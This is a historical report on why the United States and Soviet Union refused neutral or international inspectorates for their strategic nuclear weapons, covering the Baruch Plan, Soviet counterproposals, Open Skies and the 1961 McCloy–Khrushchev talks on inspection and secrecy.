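# Why the superpowers rejected third-party inspectorates for strategic arms control

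## What a third-party inspectorate is, and what the superpowers used instead

From 1946 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union talked about limiting their nuclear weapons, and in most of those talks they argued about who would check that the limits held. A recurring proposal was a third-party inspectorate, a body that checks compliance with a treaty and answers to neither rival alone, such as a United Nations agency or a group of neutral states. The two governments never accepted one for their strategic weapons, meaning their long-range nuclear weapons and the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry them. Under the treaties they concluded, each side instead monitored the other with its own intelligence services, and from the late 1980s each also admitted the other's inspectors.

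Artificial intelligence has revived interest in this record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, used it as a case study for possible agreements on advanced AI, reasoning that states checking such an agreement would also have to protect sensitive information and deal with well-resourced adversaries.

### The four jobs

Checking a treaty involves gaining access, collecting data, judging compliance and enforcing the rules. One body can do all four jobs, or several can divide them, and a government may let an outside body do one job but not another.

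How much access a treaty requires depends on what it limits. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968), a study first prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, considered instruments outside a country's borders good enough for the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Seismic and acoustic sensors and air samples can detect such explosions from a distance. The same instruments would be less effective at detecting a secret breach of a ban on making bomb material, or on making arms in general. Those bans would require on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place on a party's territory.

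Monitoring is collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. Verification is the wider process of using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the treaty. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, a book written at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), breaks the process into steps. Sensors or people gather data, technicians process it into usable form, analysts study it, and someone then judges whether the event looks like a violation. Political leaders then weigh how much the event matters and choose a response.

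The compliance judgment is the decision about whether a party has broken its obligations, as distinct from the evidence for it. People can disagree about the judgment even when the evidence is good. Krass gives the example of SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty that forbade either side to change the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Monitoring might establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence, so two honest analysts could accept the same measurements and disagree about whether a violation had taken place. Technology alone can't settle the matter, because a more sensitive alarm catches more real breaches but also more innocent events, and somebody has to decide which error is worse. Krass thinks people will usually find it fairly easy to agree on what was observed and much harder to agree on what it means.

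Enforcement is whatever follows a finding of violation, from a private diplomatic query to retaliation or the end of the treaty. International bodies have seldom had much enforcement power. The best-known inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), dates from 1957. Its "safeguards" are checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. According to Wainhouse and colleagues, the IAEA's board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials, suspend a member and report the case to the United Nations. A later chapter of Krass's book, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, adds that the agency cannot physically stop a diversion.

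For anything stronger, early planners looked to the UN Security Council. Each of its five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) can veto any substantive decision, so a superpower accused of cheating could block its own punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, called for ending the veto in that one field.

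### Four arrangements

In the most ambitious arrangement, an international authority owns and runs the dangerous plants itself, as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy. Its staff work in the plants and keep the records, so it does not need to ask for access to either. It must still inspect elsewhere to find secret plants. A serious breach would go to the United Nations for punishment.

An international or neutral inspectorate leaves the plants and weapons in national hands and sends in people who do not work for either rival. Its role can vary widely. Wainhouse and colleagues describe bodies that would only provide services to the parties, and others that would run inspections, find violations and recommend a remedy. On paper, the Soviet proposal of 1947 was closer to the second kind. Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation at the UN talks, reproduces its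 terms in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. A commission with its own inspectors would visit mines and atomic plants, investigate suspected breaches and recommend action to the Security Council. Enforcement would stay with the Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Under reciprocal inspection, each rival sends its own officials to inspect the other. This needs very little organisation. The inspectors report to their own government, which draws its own conclusions and decides what to do. If several states are involved, allies can pool their inspectors in a single team. Wainhouse and colleagues also discuss a mixed version in which a few international staff accompany the rival's inspectors. They are added because the rest of the world would be more inclined to believe an accusation that did not come from the accuser alone.

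The last arrangement is to rely on national technical means alone. These are a state's own satellites, radars, seismic stations and other remote sensors used to monitor a treaty. Nobody enters the other side's territory, and all four jobs stay within one government. Wainhouse and colleagues write that committees drawn from several agencies usually collected and assessed the data and determined whether a violation had occurred, while more senior officials chose the response. The 1963 test ban also lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so even the final sanction does not depend on an outside body.

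That description includes the word "alone" because states keep their own sensors when they agree to inspections, so national intelligence also operates under the other three arrangements. The arrangements differ in whether anybody else has a say.

### The main schemes, 1946 to 1991

*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) lists official proposals for international verification bodies. The list, since extended to 1989, has 28 entries. The table gives the schemes that mattered most to the two superpowers and the treaties they concluded on other terms.

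| Year | Proposer | Who would inspect | Who would judge | Outcome | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946 | United States (Baruch Plan) | An international authority that also owned and ran dangerous plants | The authority and the UN, with no veto over punishment | UN commission voted 10–0 for its principles, Soviet Union and Poland abstaining; deadlock by 1948 | Goldschmidt |
| 1947 | Soviet Union | An international commission with its own inspectors | The commission, with the Security Council deciding on action | No agreement | Goldschmidt |
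| 1953 | United States (IAEA) | Agency inspectors | The agency's board, reporting to the UN | Agency began in 1957; covers civil nuclear material | Dorn |
| 1955 | United States (Open Skies) | Each power, by flights over the other | Each power for itself | Soviet refusal | Dorn |
| 1961–62 | United States and Soviet Union (general disarmament) | An International Disarmament Organization | Its council, with powers in dispute | No treaty | Wainhouse and colleagues |
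| 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain (Limited Test Ban) | Each party, from outside | Each party | Entered into force | Wainhouse and colleagues |
| 1964 | United States (freeze on missiles and bombers) | Probably each side's own inspectors | Each party | No agreement | Wainhouse and colleagues |
| 1968 | United States and Soviet Union (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | IAEA inspectors, in states without nuclear weapons | The agency's board | Entered into force | Wainhouse and colleagues |
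| 1972 | United States and Soviet Union (SALT I) | Each party, by national technical means | Each party, with a joint commission for queries | Entered into force | Krass |
| 1978 | France | An international satellite agency | The states using its data | Both superpowers opposed it | SIPRI |
| 1987 | United States and Soviet Union (INF Treaty, intermediate-range missiles) | Each party, by satellite and on site | Each party | Entered into force | Baker |
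| 1991 | United States and Soviet Union (START, long-range weapons) | Each party, by satellite and on site | Each party | Entered into force | Baker |

### The puzzle

This report explains why both superpowers refused outside inspectors for their own strategic weapons but helped build such inspectorates for other states and other weapons.

"Refused" here means that the superpowers never brought an agreement into force on those terms, although they sometimes proposed one. The United States, the Soviet Union or both put their names to 11 of the 28 entries on Dorn's list, including two from Moscow in 1988. The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955 appeared in New York as a pamphlet, *Soviet Union proposes peaceful co-existence* (1955), whose full title includes the words "strict international control and inspection". It was easy to support the idea publicly, particularly when the other side was unlikely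 to accept the accompanying terms, so what the two governments were willing to sign is better evidence of what they wanted.

Washington rejected third-party inspection of its own strategic weapons but was prepared to let international inspectors see part of its nuclear industry, so the limit on their access lay somewhere between nuclear materials and the weapons themselves. In January 1964 it proposed a halt to the production of bomb material, with the IAEA doing most of the checking. In the same month it proposed a freeze on strategic missiles and bombers, which Wainhouse and colleagues expected the two sides to verify by inspecting each other. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with "direct national security significance".

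Outside strategic arms control, both governments supported international inspection. They backed IAEA safeguards in countries without nuclear weapons, and later joined a treaty banning chemical weapons that has its own international inspectorate. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, distinguishes the IAEA's work, which is to establish that a country's civil nuclear programme really is civil, from arms control between states, where the parties themselves judge whether the other side is complying. This distinction fairly describes what happened, but it doesn't explain why the superpowers kept that judgement for themselves when they had thought an international board suitable for everybody else.

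The refusal is also odd because a neutral inspectorate could protect secrets better than the rival's own inspectors. If a treaty allowed each side 1,000 missiles, the inspectorate could count them and tell the other side only whether the total was above the limit. The rival would learn nothing about where the missiles stood or how well their owner protected them. Inspectors sent by the rival would take home everything they saw. A state worried mainly about espionage should therefore prefer the neutral body, yet in 1987 the two powers agreed to admit each other's inspectors and no third party.

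Some lawyers at the time saw advantages in both rival and impartial inspectors. Dorn summarises a suggestion by Hans Linde, published in 1965, that an inspector from the rival state would give that state more confidence in the result, while an impartial one might have more freedom to look around and be more acceptable to the host. Linde preferred a team of three, with one member from the rival state, one from the host country and one who was impartial.

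A neutral inspectorate would work only if its inspectors kept what they learned secret and the inspected country's rival was willing to stake its security on their verdict without seeing the evidence.

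## International ownership of atomic energy: the Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The first Americans to study an atomic inspectorate in detail worried more that its inspectors would miss violations than that they would be dishonest. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a new body made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. The committee passed the problem to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. The best known of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In March, after seven weeks of work, the consultants recommended in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues,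 1946) that an international authority own and run every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. The document became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

Under most early proposals for controlling the bomb, nations would promise not to build it and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report started from this idea but rejected it, because countries that want atomic power do many of the same things as countries that want atomic bombs, such as mining and refining uranium and running reactors or enrichment plants. An inspector could see that a reactor was making plutonium, but had little beyond the government's word that the plutonium would not later go into bombs.

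The opening section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sets out the technical difficulties of inspection. No single checkpoint between the ore and the finished weapon was reliable enough on its own, so inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route and know the plants as well as the operators did. The science was also moving quickly. An agency that only inspected would soon know less than the engineers it was watching, and its inspectors couldn't search for a process they had never heard of.

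The consultants gave even more weight to human problems. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would check meters and accounts, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want a job of policing, auditing and looking for bad faith. They expected local people to resent so many privileged foreigners, and thought Americans would probably mind as much as anyone. They also expected that sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector, or accuse a government of doing so.

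The underlying problem was national rivalry. If each nation ran its own plants, each would suspect the others of preparing to convert them to weapons production, and that suspicion would be a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants concluded unanimously that a ban policed by inspection alone offered "no prospect of security". Nobody had yet run an atomic inspectorate, so they had no experience to go on, but their conclusion shaped the American position until the talks ended in 1949.

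### How ownership was supposed to help

The consultants proposed an alternative, an Atomic Development Authority that would take over dangerous activities from nations. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve any of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, large reactors and enrichment plants, and only its laboratories could do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still use radioactive tracers and build small research reactors. Eventually they could also run power stations under licence on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues reckoned that if atomic power came into large-scale use, the Authority's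 own plants would produce about half of it.

International ownership would change what an inspector had to prove. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what they did with the ore. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would itself be a violation. The consultants called such a mine a "red light", and they applied the same reasoning to reactors. The Authority's own research would keep its staff up to date on new methods. The consultants also thought that highly able people would join an organisation that built things.

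The Authority's geologists would still need the right to return and search any region, in any country, as knowledge of uranium deposits improved. Legal ownership also could not stop a government from sending soldiers into an international plant on its own soil. As a last defence against this, the consultants relied on a traditional balance of power. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this was meant to let a state join without fearing for its security if the Authority later broke down.

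Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. The consultants admitted that a capable state could remove the denaturant with a large effort, and that future discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the kind of denaturing the plan assumed is not technically possible. Without it, many of the national power stations classed as "safe" would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run them itself or rely on the kind of inspection the consultants had rejected.

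### What Baruch changed

Under the plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants argued that the monopoly would end anyway and that international control would only end it sooner. Acheson's committee tried to limit the loss in its covering letter. The United States would release its knowledge in steps, starting with what other governments needed in order to discuss the plan. The committee estimated that this first release might shorten another industrial nation's five-year effort to build a bomb by as much as a year. Details of the bomb's construction would come last. The committee also stressed that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority opened. It would have to stop at some stage, which the government would choose later.

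President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American case. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the Authority but spoke of "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as a way to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry. Baruch made larger changes on punishment and timing.

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. He suggested that individuals could face punishment on the principles applied at Nuremberg. His main argument for ending the veto over punishment was that there would be little time for debate, since a government that seized an international plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

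Moscow was bound to dislike the clause on the veto. Goldschmidt recalls that the Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the UN in 1945. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's 1972 study for Congress, adds that Soviet negotiators had insisted that the atomic commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. Yet the clause probably gained Washington very little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the veto as "probably strategically worthless" in this case, because the only real sanction if the agreement broke down would be a threat of war. A veto on the inspectors' daily work would have mattered more, since a government could have used it to keep them out of a suspect plant. The report the UN commission adopted that December ruled out both kinds of veto.

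Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the nations had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so foreign staff would be at work inside the Soviet Union well before the American bombs were gone. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have abandoned the process partway through with little loss.

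### Gromyko's answer: prohibit and destroy first

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order. According to OSTI's *international control*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, he wanted to consider measures to ensure compliance only after a ban on atomic weapons had taken effect. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), as Goldschmidt summarises it, required states to ban the weapons permanently and destroy existing ones within three months of ratification. Within six months they would pass national laws with severe penalties for any breach, so each government would police itself.

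In mid-1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and Goldschmidt puts its stock at about half a dozen. He describes the Soviet proposal to destroy existing bombs as unilateral American disarmament, with nobody checking that other countries complied. He also points out that the small stock was an opportunity, because the United States could not have hidden a significant number of bombs from an international count, whereas a country with thousands could hide many.

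At the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that nations had already agreed not to use gas or bacteria in war, and that a weapon designed for attacks on cities deserved a ban even more. He said a full control system would take time to work out and that eight months had already been wasted. The comparison fails on the point in dispute, because the gas agreement he described banned use in war, and victims know when someone has broken such a ban. His atomic ban also covered production, which a state could carry on secretly inside a closed factory.

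Gromyko was also dismissive of inspection. In July 1946, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the UN commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance and that no inspection could guarantee peace. Lilienthal's consultants also thought that inspection could not provide security by itself, but they concluded that an international body should own the plants, whereas Gromyko thought governments would have to rely on co-operation.

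### How Moscow came to endorse "international control"

The historian David Holloway describes criticism from within Gromyko's delegation in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center commentary on cables from Stalin's papers. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project. Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and Holloway presumes that the timing was no coincidence.

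The next day Molotov presented the UN General Assembly with a four-point proposal for general arms reductions, which began with a ban on atomic weapons but did not mention international control. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* told Stalin, whose cover name was Druzhkov, on 7 November that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan over the omission. He proposed a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system, with special inspection bodies. His only stated reason for adding it was the American criticism. He noted that if the Assembly adopted the point, Moscow would have to follow it with more specific proposals.

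Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed two days later. He thought that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of other arms reductions should end once the reductions had taken place, because after that it would be "not to our advantage". He also suggested attaching the American wording on control to the Soviet proposal, so that Moscow could describe the whole package as Russian-American. He added that the guidance on using the veto was for internal use, and that Soviet speakers should stress that they had never misused the veto.

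By late November the fifth point had grown to include two commissions, a permanent one for atomic energy and a temporary one for other arms. Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 423-424, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, asked permission to cut the words showing that the arms commission was temporary, since they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2151, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, replied "I agree".

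The cables are good evidence that bad publicity pushed Moscow into talking about inspection, but weaker evidence that its offer on atomic energy was empty. Stalin had no audience to impress when he told his foreign minister that atomic control should be permanent. But he was approving a body attached to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto applied, and neither man discussed what the inspectors would be allowed to see. Holloway warns that the care the two men took over wording does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

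On 14 December the Americans and Soviets voted for the same resolution on arms reductions, much of it in Molotov's wording. It called for an international system of control and inspection and for the prohibition of atomic weapons, but each side could read the text as supporting its own view of which should come first. Gromyko later cited the resolution as proof that the ban was urgent.

### The vote, and the Soviet control plan of 1947

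Baruch decided to make the Soviet Union take a clear position. On 30 December the UN commission adopted his principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko renewing his demand for an early ban that morning, while the 85-page report treated the ban as one part of a comprehensive control treaty. The abstentions could not block the report in the commission, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report.

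After Baruch resigned, Western diplomats and scientists spent much of 1947 filling in the details of his plan. Goldschmidt, who was among them, recalls many sessions on whether the international agency should own uranium still in the ground. They decided that it should own uranium only once it had been mined. The Soviet and Polish delegates attended the talks, determined never to accept the result. The Americans never considered carrying out the plan without the Soviet Union.

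On 11 June 1947, Gromyko offered the specific proposals that Molotov had foreseen. Nations would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would inspect them periodically. The commission would have the same member states as the existing UN commission, and its staff would come from many countries. Its inspectors could enter any facility that produced or stored atomic materials, weigh and analyse what they found, check the accounts and ask governments for explanations. The proposals did not specify who would decide when a suspicion justified a special investigation.

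Gromyko ruled out a continuous presence of inspectors in the plants, arguing that it would turn inspection into "supervision and management". A week earlier he had called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". He also still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons be in force before the nations concluded the treaty creating the inspectors.

Goldschmidt took the Soviet plan more seriously than most of his colleagues. He wrote to Paris the next day that it deserved study because he thought it had raised the odds of a general agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The commission gave it only a few meetings. On 5 April 1948 the Western majority rejected it by nine votes to two, endorsing a statement that Goldschmidt had helped write with experts from Britain, Canada and China. The majority objected that periodic visits would not prevent a state from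 diverting material between inspections, that the plan gave inspectors no effective way to find secret plants, and that it did not provide for prompt enforcement. They also thought it unrealistic to expect any nation to give up atomic weapons before it was assured that no one else could make them.

The consultants had made largely these arguments in 1946. In a later General Assembly debate, a defender of the majority plan argued that as long as nations owned the plants, no inspection could be stronger than the owners' good faith. The experts were right that periodic visits to known sites will not find secret plants. But they were comparing the Soviet plan with a perfect system that no one was going to adopt. In 1986 Goldschmidt noted that 127 states without nuclear weapons had by then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they gave up the bomb and accepted checks similar to those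 he had helped to reject. He still thought multinational management was the better system, but he blamed himself and his colleagues for rejecting a good system because they wanted a better one.

### Why the talks failed

Of the explanations for the deadlock, the negotiators themselves talked most about the order of steps. Under Baruch's order, foreign surveyors would have mapped Soviet uranium and learned the location of industrial and military sites while the United States still had its bombs, and it could then have kept them. Soviet planners counted on the secrecy of those sites as protection against atomic attack, and later Soviet objections to inspection as spying grew from the same fear. Under Gromyko's order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within months while large Soviet forces remained in Europe and nobody inspected Soviet laboratories. By April 1946, according to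 Wu, the US Army had discharged nearly 7 million people, and Washington was relying on the bomb to make up for them.

The risks were slightly greater for the Soviet Union. If the agreement collapsed, the Americans could have used the knowledge they had kept to rebuild their bombs, but the Soviet government could not have taken back what the surveyors had learned. The Soviet complaint that the stages favoured the power with the monopoly therefore had substance. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, Soviet negotiators also argued that the talks could not be fair while Washington could use that monopoly to coerce other nations.

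Both sides eventually shifted their positions on timing. At the General Assembly in 1948, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Vyshinsky, offered to let the ban and the control system begin together. Supporters of the majority plan later said that fuel would be removed from American weapons at the same time as from anyone else's. The deadlock continued because the two sides still meant different things by simultaneity. The majority plan moved by stages, and the UN commission would declare when each stage had ended. The two sides also disagreed as much as before about who should own the plants. The dispute over timing therefore explains why each government rejected the other's opening offer, but not the whole failure.

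Perhaps no sequence of steps would have satisfied Stalin, because he meant to have a bomb in any case. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, before the UN commission existed. The first Soviet reactor started up on 24 December 1946, six days before the vote on Baruch's report, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. The Wilson Center commentary reports that Gromyko, forty years after the talks, said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb.

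That is strong testimony from someone who was there, though he gave it long afterwards. The Soviet programme is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems, because any state facing a rival's monopoly would be foolish to stop work while it negotiated. Britain, which had voted for Baruch's principles, secretly decided to make its own bombs a few weeks later, and nobody takes this as proof that its vote was insincere. Gromyko also explained Stalin's attitude, saying that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

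The United States kept making bombs during the talks, and Acheson's committee had deliberately left open when production would stop. Baruch said in his speech that a country giving up its "winning weapons" would also need a guarantee against biological and gas attack, and perhaps against war itself. No treaty could have provided such a guarantee. In July 1946 Congress passed a law that, according to Wu, barred sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress had declared that effective safeguards existed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda.

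Some evidence suggests that Washington might have accepted international control. The same law provided that an international agreement on atomic energy, once approved, would override it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the people who drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal plan sincerely believed in it. As late as November 1946, Dekanozov told Stalin that the American ambassador wanted to see him and had said that Truman attached great importance to atomic control (*Cable No. 641, Dekanozov to Cde. Stalin*, 1946). Washington's behaviour makes it reasonable to infer that it would have refused, but Truman never had to decide whether to hand over the bombs because Moscow never accepted an American plan.

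Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", which seems right. Stalin's determination to build a bomb and Washington's reluctance to disarm reinforced each other, and the two governments clashed over the order of steps. The inspectors' neutrality had very little to do with it. Both governments, at least on paper, accepted international staff inside atomic plants. They were arguing about abolishing the most powerful weapon in the world, so their failure to agree is poor evidence of how they would have responded to outside inspectors verifying a more modest limit.

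### Could a milder plan have passed?

The US government had a plan based on inspection before the consultants to Dean Acheson's committee started work. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the government's leading science administrator, proposed starting with an exchange of scientific information, then setting up a UN inspection system, and finally converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Secretary of State James Byrnes took a modified version, in which the stages could overlap, to Moscow in December. It did not call for international ownership. The Soviet government agreed to set up a UN atomic energy commission. By March 1946 the consultants had persuaded Acheson's committee, which included Bush, that an agency with only police powers offered little hope of security.

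A compromise between that plan and the Soviet one of 1947 could have let nations own their plants, with international inspectors visiting them and the United States giving up its bombs as the inspections proceeded. This would have ended the dispute over international ownership, which the Soviet Union regarded as interference in its internal affairs, and Washington could have dropped the clause on punishment with little military disadvantage. But Stalin would still have had to stop his programme and Truman to give up his stockpile, both relying on inspectors whom American experts expected to miss a secret plant.

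Goldschmidt, who wondered for decades whether he had helped to ruin a unique chance, does not believe that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948. He also suspects that the Soviet leaders may have felt safe in offering inspection because they knew that their own precondition would prevent an agreement. He thinks the negotiators might have achieved an early non-proliferation treaty, reached before the hydrogen bomb, with two nuclear powers holding a limited number of weapons each. This is more believable than abolition, because neither leader would have had to disarm. It would also have left American and Soviet weapons exempt from inspection, as the treaty of 1968 did.

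## Secrecy: inspection as a source of military intelligence

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, negotiators had to think about checking the armies, bombers and missiles that both sides already owned. Soviet officials' standard reason for refusing Western inspection plans came to be that inspection meant spying. This argument justifies a refusal only if inspectors learn more than whether a state is keeping the treaty, the extra information helps the rival plan an attack or a military build-up, and this harm outweighs the value of the treaty.

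### What inspectors would see

Few people on either side doubted that inspectors would see things they were not sent to inspect. How much they saw would depend on which sites the treaty opened to them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on making that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check them without going near much else. Making the weapon is a smaller job, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and pass off as testing conventional explosives. Inspectors looking for it would have to search the bases, and would see whatever else was there.

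The CIA had reached a similar view in 1951, when it studied a proposed census of both sides' forces that inspectors would verify. Its analysts, whom Coe and Vaynman quote in an appendix, expected each side to pick up "collateral" information about the other's economy, weapon quality and troop training. They wrote that more thorough inspection would leave Moscow less room to hide things but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

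The Soviet Union seems to have objected more to exposing its military secrets than to inspection itself. In 1959 it accepted on-site inspection under the Antarctic Treaty, where inspectors could learn almost nothing about Soviet military power.

The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955 was meant to gain some of the benefits of inspection while exposing very little. International staff would man control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. An army preparing a surprise attack would have to move men and equipment through such places, so observers could raise the alarm without entering a factory or a barracks. This would have worked best against an invasion like the German one of 1941, less well against nuclear bombers, and hardly at all against long-range missiles, which can fire from where they stand. Nor could the observers establish whether a country had more weapons than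 a treaty allowed. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, still welcomed the proposals at the Geneva summit that July. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, he thought they brought the two sides closer together.

### Eisenhower's offer and Khrushchev's answer

At the same session, on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower made a much bolder proposal, later known as Open Skies. The two countries would give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments". Each would then provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Neither would have to reduce its forces yet. Eisenhower admitted that American experts had found no inspection method that could ensure the elimination of nuclear weapons. He offered the flights as protection against surprise attack and as the start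 of a better system.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, gave his answer at the buffet afterwards. Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, took notes and described the answer as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said that the flights would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He also complained that the proposal left armaments as they were and even allowed them to grow. Eisenhower then told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

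Eisenhower's example did not help his case, since armies in wartime use such photographs to choose targets. A picture of bombers parked on an airfield reassures the other side, but it also shows where to bomb them. Khrushchev's complaint about armaments was also reasonable, because he was being asked to accept the exposure without any disarmament in return. However, he gave no weight to the benefit Eisenhower had in mind, that both sides would have less fear of a surprise attack.

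Khrushchev later called the offer an "espionage plot", according to History.com's *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*. But the Soviet position kept changing. In November 1955 the foreign minister, Molotov, said that Moscow could consider aerial photography at the concluding stage of disarmament. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that Soviet negotiators then withdrew even this and grew more hostile by the month. A year later, however, the Soviet government was prepared to consider flights over a strip of Europe extending 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two alliances. In 1957 it offered to open about 2.78 million square miles of its eastern territory in exchange for a similar area of the United States. Most Soviet industry lay much further west, and, as with Antarctica, Moscow was more willing to allow foreign inspection where it would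 reveal less.

### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

The two governments argued about secrecy most precisely in 1961. President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, were trying to agree on principles for new talks about "general and complete disarmament", which would leave countries only the forces they needed to keep order at home. They met in Washington in June, Moscow in July and New York in September, according to a joint report to the United Nations.

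During the Moscow round McCloy also spent nearly twelve hours with Khrushchev over two days, talking mainly about Berlin but also at length about inspection. *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), the Soviet notes of the meeting, shows Khrushchev rejecting the inspections proposed for a nuclear test ban, whose number the two sides were still disputing. He said that groups roaming the country would give American military planners what they had already sought through Open Skies and the flight of the U-2 spy plane. But "when there are no weapons, there is also no espionage," he told McCloy, and under general disarmament he would accept inspection without a veto, with factories and scientific institutes open, while disarmament was still going on.

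McCloy replied that inspectors who watched a country destroy some of its weapons could not work out how many were left unless somebody had checked how many it started with. A government might also demolish three weapons factories and build three more elsewhere. The danger from hidden weapons would grow as disarmament went on, because even one bomb would matter enormously in a disarmed world.

Khrushchev agreed that nobody could find out how many bombs a country had hidden. He proposed to start by destroying the missiles, aircraft and bases needed to deliver them, after which the bombs would not matter. McCloy answered that a country could hide missiles too, in forests or mountains.

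The next day Khrushchev explained why he would not let inspectors establish the starting number. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961) records him saying that inspecting everything first would be "monitoring without disarmament", and therefore just intelligence. The Americans, he said, would see what the Soviet Union had and might then drop the idea of disarming. He wanted inspection in stages, each covering only the disarmament agreed for it. He repeated the 1955 offer of inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, but he would not let anyone near Soviet missiles and launch pads as long as the United States kept bases abroad.

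Washington could not accept the Soviet position because it would never know what weapons Moscow still had. Moscow could not accept the American position because it would have to reveal its whole arsenal while the United States was still armed. Both objections were sound, and fully meeting one would have made the other worse.

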